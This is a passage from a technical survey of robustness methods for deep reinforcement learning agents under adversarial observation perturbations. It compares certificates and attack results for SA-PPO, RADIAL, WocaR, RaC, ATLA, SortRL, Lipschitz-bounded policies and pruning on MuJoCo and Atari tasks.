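Training with bounds produces agents that are easier to certify. For each state in the test episodes, Zhang and colleagues computed an upper limit on the KL divergence between the action distributions with and without a perturbation. They used plain IBP for SA-PPO and the tighter CROWN for ordinary PPO, so SA-PPO's smaller limits come from training and not from a better verifier.

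The table converts these limits into shifts of the mean, using KL = ½(d/σ)², and then into total variation distances. The conversions are rough because the published figures summarise many states.

| Task | KL limit, ordinary PPO | KL limit, SA-PPO with bounds | Shift for SA-PPO | Total variation for SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.2 | 0.123 | 0.50σ | 0.20 |
| Walker2d | 31.6 | 0.098 | 0.44σ | 0.18 |
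| Humanoid | 925,140 | 3.53 | 2.7σ | 0.82 |
| Needed for an informative bound | | 0.00008 | 0.0125σ | 0.005 |

For Hopper, the certified distance is about 40 times too large. Multiplying 0.20 by α gives a possible loss of about 4,000M, but the agent's return cannot exceed 100M. For Humanoid, the distance is more than 160 times too large.

A more precise verifier would probably not help enough. The image classifier that Mao and colleagues trained on IBP bounds had a tightness of 0.80, so exact verification would have narrowed its output intervals by only a fifth. If the shift in Hopper's torques is proportional to the perturbation budget ε, the budget would have to fall from 0.075 to about 0.002, half the 1/255 that Yang and colleagues used for their MuJoCo certificates.

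Humanoid's certificate is much weaker than Hopper's, although its agent withstood the attacks much better. Part of the gap between the certificates comes from Humanoid having more torques, because the KL divergence adds up over all of them. Even per torque, Humanoid's limit is about five times Hopper's (0.21 against 0.04). Its larger observations plausibly explain some of the remaining gap, since they widen the intervals in the first layer. Dimension therefore seems to affect the bounds, even where it has no visible effect on measured robustness.

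Zhang and colleagues obtained strong certificates for a single step with SA-DDPG. They certified a range for each torque, on a scale from −1 to 1. On Hopper, the width of this range averaged 1.45 out of a possible 2 for an ordinary DDPG agent, and SA-DDPG reduced it to 0.025. On Ant, it fell from 1.39 to 0.057, even with 111 observation dimensions and a budget of 0.2.

The certified ranges are poor predictors of the return, however. Hopper had the narrowest average range of the five tasks, yet attacks reduced its return by 62%. InvertedPendulum had by far the widest, 0.79, and attacks did not reduce its return. An average can hide a few states with wide ranges, and an attack may push the robot into states that the tester never certified. Hopper may also fall because of small torque errors that all point the same way.

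Theorem 5 can't turn the narrow torque ranges into a guarantee either. The certified Euclidean distance between Hopper's clean and attacked actions is 0.050. Bringing the total variation distance below 0.005 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 4 to torques that lie between −1 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a "certified reward", comparable to the certified accuracy of a classifier, is impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks, because bound propagation gives bounds on the action but not on the rewards and states that follow from it. "Impossible" is too strong, because Theorem 5 certifies the return whenever rewards are bounded, although that certificate is too loose to use.

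Later work has continued to use the theorem to guide training. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) combine the theorem (with the uncorrected constant) and a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Deleting weights from the network (pruning) can never raise that limit, so they conclude that pruning never makes a policy less robust. However, the proof covers only the bound, which they acknowledge can be loose. In their Walker2d experiments, measured robustness rose at first, then collapsed once they had removed more than half of the weights. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because training continued between deletions and could enlarge the remaining weights. Moderate pruning raised the return under attack to between 1.1 and 1.6 times that of an unpruned agent trained with the SA penalty.

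### Why there may be no best policy

Theorem 5 of the SA-MDP paper is about a given policy, while Theorems 3 and 4 are about finding the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove Theorems 3 and 4 using the three-state environment mentioned at the start.

In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next state, and moving from state 3 takes it back to state 1. The agent earns 1 point for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or state 3. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states at any time. With γ = 0.99, the returns from each starting state are as follows.

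| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in 2 and 3, no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, with the adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A deterministic policy that stays after some observations and moves on after others earns no reward, because the adversary can show it an observation that triggers the wrong action. The only other deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move on", and each has a starting state from which it does worse than tossing a coin. This proves Theorem 3, that a random policy can have an advantage no deterministic policy matches.

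By Theorem 4, there may be no optimal policy, meaning one at least as good as every other policy from every state. In this environment, an optimal policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3. It could do so only by staying after every observation, because the adversary would exploit any observation that sometimes made the policy move. But then it would earn 0 from state 1, where tossing a coin earns 50.

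The theorem covers only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current observation. An agent with memory could do better. If it knew its starting state, it could track its own moves and ignore the adversary's false observations. Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that recurrent policies, which can remember earlier observations, were sometimes more robust on continuous control tasks.

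The counterexample also relies on an adversary that can make any state look like any other. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that a deterministic, stationary optimal policy does exist if perturbations never change which action is best. This is the same policy that is optimal without an adversary. The assumption is reasonable for many Atari frames, where a slightly brighter pixel doesn't change the right move. It is harder to defend for torques, because the best torque usually changes at least slightly with the robot's posture.

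Theorem 4 is less of an obstacle for MuJoCo than it may sound, because episodes start from a narrow range of postures. Researchers can aim for the best average return from those postures rather than seek one policy that is best from every state. But SA-PPO does not aim for that average directly. It penalises every change in the action equally, whether the change would make the robot fall or have no effect on its reward.

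## Optimising a worst-case objective: RADIAL, WocaR and constrained training

RADIAL and WocaR-RL use bounds on the action similar to SA-PPO's and also estimate the return each action leads to. Training can then concentrate on the changes that would reduce the agent's reward.

### RADIAL: bounding the PPO loss

PPO scores each action by its advantage A, the amount by which the expected return after that action exceeds the policy's average from the same state. It also computes a ratio r, which is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. (For torques, these are probability densities.) PPO then minimises the average of

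−min(rA, clip(r, 1 − η, 1 + η) × A)

where clip keeps r between the two limits and η is usually 0.2. Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than 20% in one update.

RADIAL-PPO adds a worst-case copy of this loss. Oikarinen and colleagues run IBP on the policy network to find limits on the mean torques over the whole box B(s). If an action has a positive advantage, they compute r from the lowest probability that the action could have within those limits. If its advantage is negative, they use the highest. No allowed observation can then make the loss for that action any higher. The training loss is

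κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss

with κ = 0.5 on MuJoCo.

For a single torque with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the density at torque a is proportional to exp(−(a − μ)²/2σ²). The density is lowest when μ is as far from a as the limits allow, and highest when μ is as close as possible.

For example, the small policy from the section on bound propagation has a mean torque of 0 at the observation (0.1, 0), and IBP gives limits of −0.3 and 0.3. Suppose σ is 0.5, the agent has tried three torques in this state, and the policy has not yet changed, so r = 1 without an adversary.

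| Torque tried | Advantage | Worst mean within the limits | Worst-case r | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.52 | −2 | −1.03 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.3 | 1.52 | 1 | 1.52 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 0.3 | 2.18 | 1 | 2.18 |
| Average | | | | 0 | 0.89 |

In the first row, for instance, r is exp(−0.7²/0.5) divided by exp(−0.4²/0.5), or 0.52. The combined loss is 0.44. Training can reduce this loss by narrowing the limits on the mean, or by moving the mean so that the bad torques become unlikely wherever the adversary pushes it.

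The bound is loose here because the first two rows put the mean at −0.3 and the third puts it at 0.3. No single observation can do both, and the mean can only reach ±0.2. One false observation could cause an average loss of at most 0.28 for these three torques, less than a third of the bound.

A low worst-case loss is also weak evidence of a high return. PPO uses its loss to choose the next policy update, and the advantage estimates in that loss come from episodes without an adversary, as do the Q-values behind CARRL's certificates.

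On Hopper, RADIAL-PPO averaged a reward of 3,738 without an attack and 3,252 under the maximal action difference (MAD) attack at ε = 0.075. SA-PPO averaged 3,165 under the same attack. RADIAL's lead was much larger on Walker2d (4,475 to 3,264), but SA-PPO was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.15. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried an attack that learns a model of the robot's motion and looks three steps ahead for the perturbation that pushes the robot furthest off course. It did about as much damage as MAD. Neither attack searches for perturbations that reduce the reward, so both are weak tests.

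### WocaR: learning the value of an action under attack

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. They motivate it with an agent that can walk home by two routes, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are fine without an adversary, but near the bomb even a small change in the agent's action can be fatal. An agent that learns only to limit such changes may still choose the dangerous route.

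WocaR therefore learns a second action value, Q_wc(s, a), which is the return from taking action a now and facing the strongest adversary from the next step onwards. It satisfies

Q_wc(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ × min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′)]

where A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that the adversary can make the policy take in the next state. An ordinary update would use the action that the policy intends to take in s′, and this one uses the worst action that the adversary can cause.

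Suppose the short route is worth 10, the long route 8 and the bomb −100, with no discounting. If A_adv in the state beside the bomb contains both "walk on" and "step left onto the bomb", the worst-case value of setting off on the short route is −100. The worst-case value of the long route is still 8 if the adversary can do no harm there, so an agent that gives Q_wc enough weight takes the long route.

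Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to the exact worst-case value if A_adv is exact. For torques, they describe replacing A_adv with the box of actions that bound propagation returns. The box contains every action the adversary can cause and usually some that it can't, so the recursion gives a lower bound on the worst-case value. This bound would be a return certificate if it were computed exactly.

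The other steps are approximations that can make the worst case look better than it is. WocaR searches the box for the worst action with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may not find it. It stores Q_wc in a neural network fitted to sampled transitions, and nothing bounds that network's error. Liang and colleagues also report using PGD, an attack, to compute the policy's limits in their PPO experiments. Limits found by an attack can be too narrow, so even the action set may omit actions the policy could take under perturbation.

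In the Walker2d and Ant experiments, the learned Q_wc values rose and fell with the measured returns under attack, but on a different scale because the training code normalises rewards. Q_wc is therefore a useful training signal, but its value is not a guaranteed return.

The policy is trained on three terms:

PPO loss − κ₁ × average of Q_wc(s, a) + κ₂ × average of w(s) × SA penalty

The second term favours actions that remain good under attack. The third is the SA-PPO penalty with a weight w(s) for each state, which Liang and colleagues define as the difference in value between the best and worst actions. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of move hardly matters. For PPO, they approximate it as the ordinary value of the state minus the lowest Q_wc. The weight improved robustness on all four MuJoCo tasks they tested, and it also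 helped when they added it to SA-PPO.

### One family of bounds, and a weight that adapts

Andam and colleagues derive all three penalties from a 2017 theorem that bounds the difference in return between any two policies. They apply it to an agent with and without an adversary. The theorem contains a function that the user may choose freely, and three choices give three bounds on the gap, meaning the discounted return that the agent loses to the adversary:

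SA: gap ≤ 2M/(1 − γ)² × E[D]

RADIAL: gap ≤ −E[A(s, a_wc)]/(1 − γ) + 2γA_max/(1 − γ)² × E[D]

WocaR: gap ≤ −E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + 4M/(1 − γ)² × E[D]

The first line is the corrected form of Theorem 5 from the SA-MDP paper, with M and the total variation distance D as before. A_max is the largest absolute advantage. The averages are over the states the unattacked agent visits. The action a_wc comes from the attacked policy and a from the unattacked one, and A_wc is the advantage computed from worst-case values.

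The SA penalty appears in every line, and Andam and colleagues give this as the reason that adding it to RADIAL or WocaR improves robustness. The argument is reasonable for RADIAL but empty for WocaR, because E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1 − γ) equals the gap, by an identity they use in their proofs. The third line is therefore "gap ≤ −gap + twice the SA bound", which is the SA bound rearranged. WocaR may still work, since it is trained directly to raise the return under attack, but this inequality doesn't explain why.

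Their second idea concerns the weight λ on the robustness penalty, which researchers normally choose by trial and error and then keep fixed. Andam and colleagues instead maximise the return subject to a constraint: the agent may lose at most a fraction η of its current return to the adversary. After each batch they update

λ ← max{0, λ + ν × (estimated bound on the gap − allowed gap)}

where ν is a step size. The weight grows while the estimate exceeds the allowance and shrinks once it falls below. They call the approach RaC (robustness as a constraint). RaC-SA uses the SA bound and RaC-Radial the RADIAL bound. A third version, RaC-Mono, requires the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next.

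If the algorithm enforced the first constraint exactly, every trained agent would come with a return certificate. In practice, four changes remove the proof:

- The data come from the previous policy, so the full bound has a further term for how much the policy has changed since. Andam and colleagues drop it and rely on PPO's clipping to keep updates small.
- They replace M and A_max, which are maxima over all states and actions, with the largest values in the current batch.
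- They estimate the averages from the same batch.
- They rescale the constraint's gradient to the size of the return's gradient.

They prove a limit on how far the constraint can be violated when the first term is dropped, but the limit is very large. For RaC-SA it is 4M/(1 − γ)² times the distance between successive policies. Even if clipping kept every action's probability within 20% of its old value, that distance could reach 0.1. At γ = 0.99 the limit would then allow a violation of 4,000M, which is 40 times the largest possible return of 100M.

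The constraint is also extremely strict. With η = 20%, the allowed gap is at most 20M, so RaC-SA's average D must stay below 0.001. The certified limit for SA-PPO on Hopper corresponds to a distance of about 0.20. If the RaC agents had similar distances, the constraint never held and λ rose to its cap, which Andam and colleagues tuned between 0.05 and 1. The method would then be an ordinary penalty that starts small and grows. That could still be useful, since RaC does not use the gradual increase in ε that the other methods need.

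### Testing against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues tested eight methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. All the policies had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 2 million steps, which took between 2.2 and 3.2 hours on ordinary processors. The researchers attacked these policies with Robust Sarsa (RS) and two newer methods, SA-RL and PA-AD. SA-RL uses reinforcement learning to train a network that chooses the perturbations. PA-AD also uses reinforcement learning, but exploits access to the agent's policy network.

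An attack's success depends on its settings, so many versions were trained for every method and task: 1,296 PA-AD, 600 SA-RL and 432 RS attackers. These cover 776 combinations of settings, with three random seeds each. Every attacker played 1,000 episodes. One complete sweep took about 1,382 CPU-hours, so attacking an agent thoroughly takes far more compute than training it.

The table shows the return without an attack, then the lowest return under the three kinds of attack. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the episodes, so that a few extreme episodes don't dominate it.

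| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR without SA | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
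| WocaR + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding the SA penalty to RADIAL or WocaR raised the return under attack in all six cases, sometimes by more than 4,000 points. The penalty was unreliable on its own. It worked fairly well on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d the agent's return fell from 6,129 to 401.

The case for the adaptive weight is weaker. A RaC method has the best return under attack on each task, but not always the same one. Of the nine comparisons between a RaC method and the closest fixed-weight method (SA, RADIAL + SA, or WocaR + SA), RaC has the higher return in six, once by only 6 points. On Walker2d, RaC-Mono scores more than 2,800 below WocaR + SA. Each result is for a single agent, and the returns of RaC-Radial on Walker2d had a standard deviation of at least 1,300 between episodes. The results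 also depend on the tolerance η. When Andam and colleagues tightened it from 20% to 10%, RaC-Radial's return on HalfCheetah under RS attacks fell from 4,680 to 888.

Hopper is the hardest of the three tasks to defend, although it has the fewest observation dimensions. The best agent there kept 57% of its return, compared with 96% on HalfCheetah and 83% on Walker2d. Balancing on one leg probably leaves less room for error. Andam and colleagues did not test Ant or Humanoid, so their results don't cover tasks with hundreds of observation dimensions.

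### Why the published figures disagree

Researchers have reported very different levels of robustness for the same methods. The next table compares returns under PA-AD alone. The middle column comes from *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024), which used RADIAL and WocaR as baselines.

| Method and task | Liang and colleagues | Belaire and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
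|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL, Hopper | 1,439 | 2,288 | 937 |
| RADIAL, Walker2d | 1,395 | 3,703 | 824 |
| RADIAL, HalfCheetah | 2,674 | 3,441 | 4,033 |
| WocaR, Hopper | 2,579 | 2,387 | 727 (1,218 with SA) |
| WocaR, Walker2d | 2,722 | 3,895 | 284 (4,466 with SA) |
| WocaR, HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 4,148 | 51 (4,458 with SA) |

The strength of the attack explains part of the disagreement. Oikarinen and colleagues tested RADIAL mainly with MAD and measured 3,252 on Hopper. Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers for each type of reinforcement learning attack and got 1,439, and Andam and colleagues trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers and got 937. Belaire and colleagues, whose figures for RADIAL on Hopper and Walker2d are the highest in the table, trained their PA-AD attacker for 500 episodes, which is at most 500,000 steps, a quarter of the number Andam and colleagues used for each attacker.

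The agents in the HalfCheetah row for RADIAL must have been different, because a larger set of attackers can't explain why the agent that faced the most attackers did best. Liang and colleagues trained 30 agents per method and reported one of middling performance. Andam and colleagues searched for good settings, kept the agents with high clean returns, discarded those that did badly against 40 RS attackers, and reported the most robust of the rest.

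"WocaR" also refers to two different methods. Liang and colleagues include the weighted SA penalty, and Andam and colleagues' plain WocaR leaves it out, so the fall from 5,666 to −89 on HalfCheetah is not a failed replication. When Andam and colleagues added the penalty, their agents did better than the original on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and about half as well on Hopper. The two groups still disagree about WocaR without the penalty, because Liang and colleagues also tested that version and found that it did better than methods trained against a learned adversary.

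Training time and tuning also affect the results. Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL for about 4.1 million steps, after which its clean return on Walker2d was 5,251. It was 2,143 when Liang and colleagues stopped at 2 million steps, and 3,114 when Andam and colleagues did the same. For SA, Liang and colleagues tried penalty weights of up to 1, whereas Andam and colleagues only went up to 0.1. They also selected agents first by clean return, so their SA agent that scored 6,129 on Walker2d may have had a very light penalty.

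### Training against a learned adversary

A different approach needs no bounds. If the agent's policy stays fixed, choosing perturbations is a Markov decision process in which the adversary earns whatever reward the agent loses. Zhang and colleagues used this in 2021 to create SA-RL. Against an ordinary PPO agent on Ant, RS had cut the return from 5,687 to 268. SA-RL cut it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

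They also showed that narrow bounds on a network are not enough to make an agent robust. In a small grid world, they gave an agent an exact table of the best moves instead of a neural network. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one cell still repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. A policy that remembered its earlier observations and moves avoided almost all of the harm.

Their training method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), alternates between updating the adversary against the current agent and updating the agent against the current adversary. Basic ATLA did worse than SA-PPO on all four tasks. The difference was largest on Ant, where the lowest return under any attack was 33 for ATLA and 2,511 for SA-PPO. Giving the policy memory helped, and a policy with both memory and the SA penalty beat SA-PPO on all four tasks, with a lowest return of 3,765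 on Ant. Even this version used no bounds, because computing them for a network with memory takes too long. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the penalty with two steps of SGLD.

PA-ATLA trains in the same way against the stronger PA-AD adversary. Liang and colleagues compared it with the other methods under random noise and four deliberate attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD. The table gives each agent's lowest return. In the table, "ATLA" refers to the version with memory and the SA penalty.

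| Task | SA-PPO | RADIAL | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 856 | 1,439 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 1,042 | 1,395 | 1,224 | 2,248 | 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,512 | 2,674 | 2,576 | 3,840 | 4,269 |
| Ant, ε = 0.15 | −1,296 | 1,544 | 220 | 2,986 | 3,164 |

PA-ATLA is clearly better than SA-PPO and RADIAL, and WocaR is better still, though WocaR's developers ran the comparison. The Ant row also shows the main risk of training against an adversary, which is that the agent overfits to that adversary. The ATLA agent scored 3,765 under SA-RL, the attack it trained on, but only 220 under PA-AD. Liang and colleagues saw another possible sign of overfitting on Walker2d, where a PA-ATLA agent had learned to hop on one leg. Their WocaR agent lowered its body instead.

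Observation dimension also seems to matter most on Ant. PA-AD drove SA-PPO to a negative return only on Ant, where basic ATLA also failed almost completely. Ant's 111 observation dimensions could explain both results, since they give the adversary more ways to do harm and make a good adversary harder to learn. But WocaR kept 57% of its clean return on Ant, not much less than the 65% to 71% it kept on the smaller robots.

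Training against a learned adversary takes longer, because the adversary needs its own experience. Using one graphics card model throughout, Liang and colleagues measured these training times:

| Method | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3.0 hours | 8.9 hours |
| RADIAL | 3.2 hours | 10.2 hours |
| WocaR | 2.3 hours | 8.7 hours |
| ATLA | 5.6 hours | 12.8 hours |
| PA-ATLA | 5.2 hours | 12.3 hours |

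Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL in about 1.5 hours on a desktop processor, roughly two thirds of the time SA-PPO took with its tighter bounds. Computing bounds during training therefore takes little time on these robots, so a shortage of computing power can't be why they lack return certificates.

Some later methods use neither bounds nor a learned adversary during training. A3B, from Belaire and colleagues, takes the true states that could underlie the current observation and gives more weight to those where an adversary would have gained most by showing that observation. It then trains the policy to choose actions whose reward would be similar across those states. Under PA-AD, A3B beat both RADIAL and WocaR on all four tasks, scoring 2,580 on Hopper and 3,205 on Ant. Another recent method, Protected, did better than A3B on every task except HalfCheetah, but it prepares several policies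 and needs about 800 episodes against the actual adversary to learn which to use, too many for a robot that breaks when it falls.

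## Building policies with limited sensitivity

Training with bounds or penalties encourages a network's output to stay steady when its input changes slightly. Another approach is to design the network so that a small input change can only change the output by a limited amount, whatever weights it learns.

A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y

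If a policy has Lipschitz constant L and the adversary changes the observation by at most ε, the action changes by at most Lε. This gives a bounded-action certificate for every state and requires no extra computation at run time, because L is known in advance.

Computing the smallest valid L for an ordinary network is NP-hard, so researchers use upper bounds. The simplest is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. ReLU and tanh have constant 1, so only the weights affect the product. In the small policy used earlier to illustrate bound propagation, a shift of ε in both coordinates moves each hidden unit by up to 2ε and the torque by up to twice that, so the product is 4. At ε = 0.1, this bounds the change in torque at 0.4, compared with 0.3 from IBP and a true maximum of 0.2. The product can be even looser than IBP because it doesn't account for where the ReLUs output zero.

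The constant also depends on how distance is measured. The perturbation budget limits the largest change in any coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), but many designs bound how much the output can change relative to the Euclidean length of the input change (the ℓ2 norm). A certificate based on a Euclidean constant weakens as the number of dimensions grows, because an adversary that moves all d coordinates by ε produces a change of length ε√d, which is 3.3ε for Hopper, 19ε for the older Humanoid and 84ε for an Atari frame.

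### Layers that waste less of the limit

The usual design is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies it to walking robots.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compared it with newer designs on Pong. Cayley layers use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The Sandwich design constrains each layer as a whole, including its activation, so a single matrix may stretch a vector if the rest of the layer compensates. The table gives the average score without an attack and the size of the Euclidean attack needed to make the Sandwich policy lose.

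| Limit on L | Spectral normalisation | Cayley | Sandwich | Attack that beats Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 183 |
| 10 | −19.4 | 17.8 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| 20 | −18.7 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 99 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 58 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 43 |

An ordinary network scored 20.1 and lost to an attack of size 19.5. A Sandwich policy with a limit of 10 withstood attacks ten times larger, and its clean score was about half a point lower. Spectral normalisation with the same limit lost nearly every point. Barbara and colleagues searched for the greatest sensitivity of the networks limited to 5 and found 4.16 for Sandwich but only 1.14 for spectral normalisation, which had made the network far smoother than the limit required. A poor score at a small L can therefore result from the network's design rather than the limit.

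### SortRL

SortRL, which Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, limits sensitivity in the ℓ∞ norm directly. It uses SortNet, the architecture that holds the certified record on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Each unit adds a learned bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes

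output = Σᵢ (1 − ρ)ρⁱ⁻¹ × (i-th largest value)

With ρ = 0.3, the weights are 0.7, 0.21, 0.063 and so on. Training changes only the biases. For two inputs whose absolute values after adding the biases are 0.6 and 0.3, the output is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.483. If the adversary moves each input by up to 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.091.

None of these steps can increase the largest change in any coordinate. Adding a bias doesn't change differences, absolute values and sorting never increase the largest difference, and the weights sum to less than 1, so the weighted sum can't increase it either. A stack of such layers therefore has L = 1 for any depth and number of inputs, with no factor of √d.

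The network scores each action, as a DQN does. An adversary can lower the best score and raise the runner-up by at most ε each, so the action cannot change if the gap between them exceeds 2ε, which takes one subtraction to check.

SortNets are awkward to train directly with reinforcement learning. The outputs of a SortNet layer are never negative, so an offset builds up from layer to layer unless the network subtracts each layer's average output. In reinforcement learning, that average keeps drifting as the agent reaches new states. Nie and colleagues avoid the problem by training an ordinary DQN or PPO agent as a teacher, recording 50,000 to 100,000 of its decisions, and training the SortNet to imitate them. A second loss term widens the gap between the student's top two scores when the student chooses the same action as the teacher and the gap is below a threshold of about 2ε. The weight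 on imitation falls during training, so the emphasis shifts from matching the teacher to widening the gap.

SortRL was tested on CartPole, Acrobot, MountainCar, LunarLander, four Atari games and two ProcGen games, whose levels are randomly generated. All of these tasks have discrete actions, and none is a MuJoCo task. The table shows returns without an attack and under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 5/255.

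| Game | RADIAL-DQN | SortRL | Actions certified at 1/255, RADIAL-DQN | Actions certified at 1/255, SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.2 / 29.1 | 33.9 / 33.9 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoadRunner | 44,495 / 23,820 | 43,697 / 40,905 | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| Pong | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 89.5% | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,350 / 1,183 | 1,324 / 1,318 | 98.2% | 99.7% |

The certificates cover a perturbation budget only a fifth of the attack's, so the robustness at 5/255 is measured but not proven. For the video games, the researchers also added two ordinary layers to make the network more expressive and bounded them with IBP, which makes the method less simple. On RoadRunner, an agent trained on gradually stronger attacks scored higher than SortRL at ε = 5/255 and 10/255, and SortRL was ahead only at 15/255.

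A SortNet can output torques. With L = 1 and ε = 0.075, no Hopper torque could change by more than 0.075 on a scale from −1 to 1. It is unclear whether a policy that steady can hop, and Nie and colleagues did not try it.

### Limits on MuJoCo policies

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained policies with limited sensitivity for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. The networks learned to copy an expert agent's actions from 100 recorded episodes. Each layer had a trainable cap on its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, and a penalty applied whenever the product of the caps exceeded a target L.

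The table gives returns without an attack and under the most harmful attack at ε = 0.03. The last column is Lε, which is valid if training met its target.

| Task | Target L | Ordinary copy | Limited copy | Largest change in one torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 / 889 | 3,330 / 1,094 | 1.5 |
| Walker2d | 30 | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,370 / 2,268 | 0.9 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,313 / 3,548 | 0.15 |

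The limits barely reduced clean return and helped under attack, though only slightly on Hopper. The first two are weak certificates. Each Hopper torque has a range of 2, so a guarantee that none changes by more than 1.5 rules out very little. Bound propagation confined the torques of an SA-DDPG Hopper agent to ranges averaging 0.025 wide, at a larger nominal ε. A global constant must hold at the steepest part of the policy, even if the robot rarely reaches it, whereas bound propagation only has to cover the box around one observation.

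Humanoid has by far the most observation dimensions of the three tasks, yet it worked with the smallest constant. The comparison is rough because the observations and torques are on different scales, but it does not suggest that observations with more dimensions require a more sensitive policy.

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on the lost return for policies without randomness, for which the value-gap theorem behind SA-PPO is useless:

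loss ≤ Lε/(1 − γ) × [L_r + γR_max L_P/(1 − γ)]

R_max is the largest reward, and L_r and L_P measure how fast the reward and the next-state probabilities change with the state and action. The earlier theorem lacked this kind of information about the environment. But L_P is measured in total variation. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so two slightly different torques lead to two slightly different states, and the total variation distance between those outcomes is 1 however close they are. No finite L_P exists, so this theorem gives no guarantee for MuJoCo's robots. The experiments report rewards under attack.

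### Pruning

The pruning theorem of Pedley and colleagues assumes a feedforward network whose activations have known Lipschitz constants, and either discrete actions chosen by softmax or Gaussian torques with a fixed spread. Their limit on sensitivity, L̃, multiplies, over all layers, the smaller of two quantities:

- the square root of the sum of the squared weights
- √(largest column sum × largest row sum), using absolute values

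Setting a weight to zero can't increase either quantity. The loss of return is at most αcL̃ε, where α is the constant from the value-gap theorem and c depends on the policy's noise.

Pruning can still increase the true sensitivity. Suppose two hidden units both equal x, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, so no adversary can change it. Deleting the second unit's outgoing weight makes the output equal to x, which raises the true sensitivity from 0 to 1 while L̃ falls from 2 to 1.41. The title *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* is therefore wrong if robustness is measured by how much an adversary can change the policy's output.

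The bound is also far from informative at their settings. With γ = 0.99 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, αc is about 79,000 times the largest reward. As noted earlier, no loss can exceed 100 times the largest reward, so the bound is useful only when L̃ε is below about 0.0013. The proof measures ε as a Euclidean length, and Hopper's box at 0.075 reaches a length of 0.25, so L̃ would have to be below about 0.005. A single layer of 256 by 256 orthogonal weights, a standard initialization that they use, contributes a factor of roughly 14 to L̃, even though it doesn't stretch any vector.

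Pedley and colleagues do not evaluate this bound for any trained agent. They report improving "certified robustness" by up to 25%, but they measure it as the return under four attacks: random noise, a critic-based attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa. They trained for 50 million steps with five random seeds per setting. The table gives results for pruning the smallest weights, at the pruning level that worked best, as multiples of the unpruned agent's return.

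| Task | Weights deleted | Clean return | Return under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.24 |

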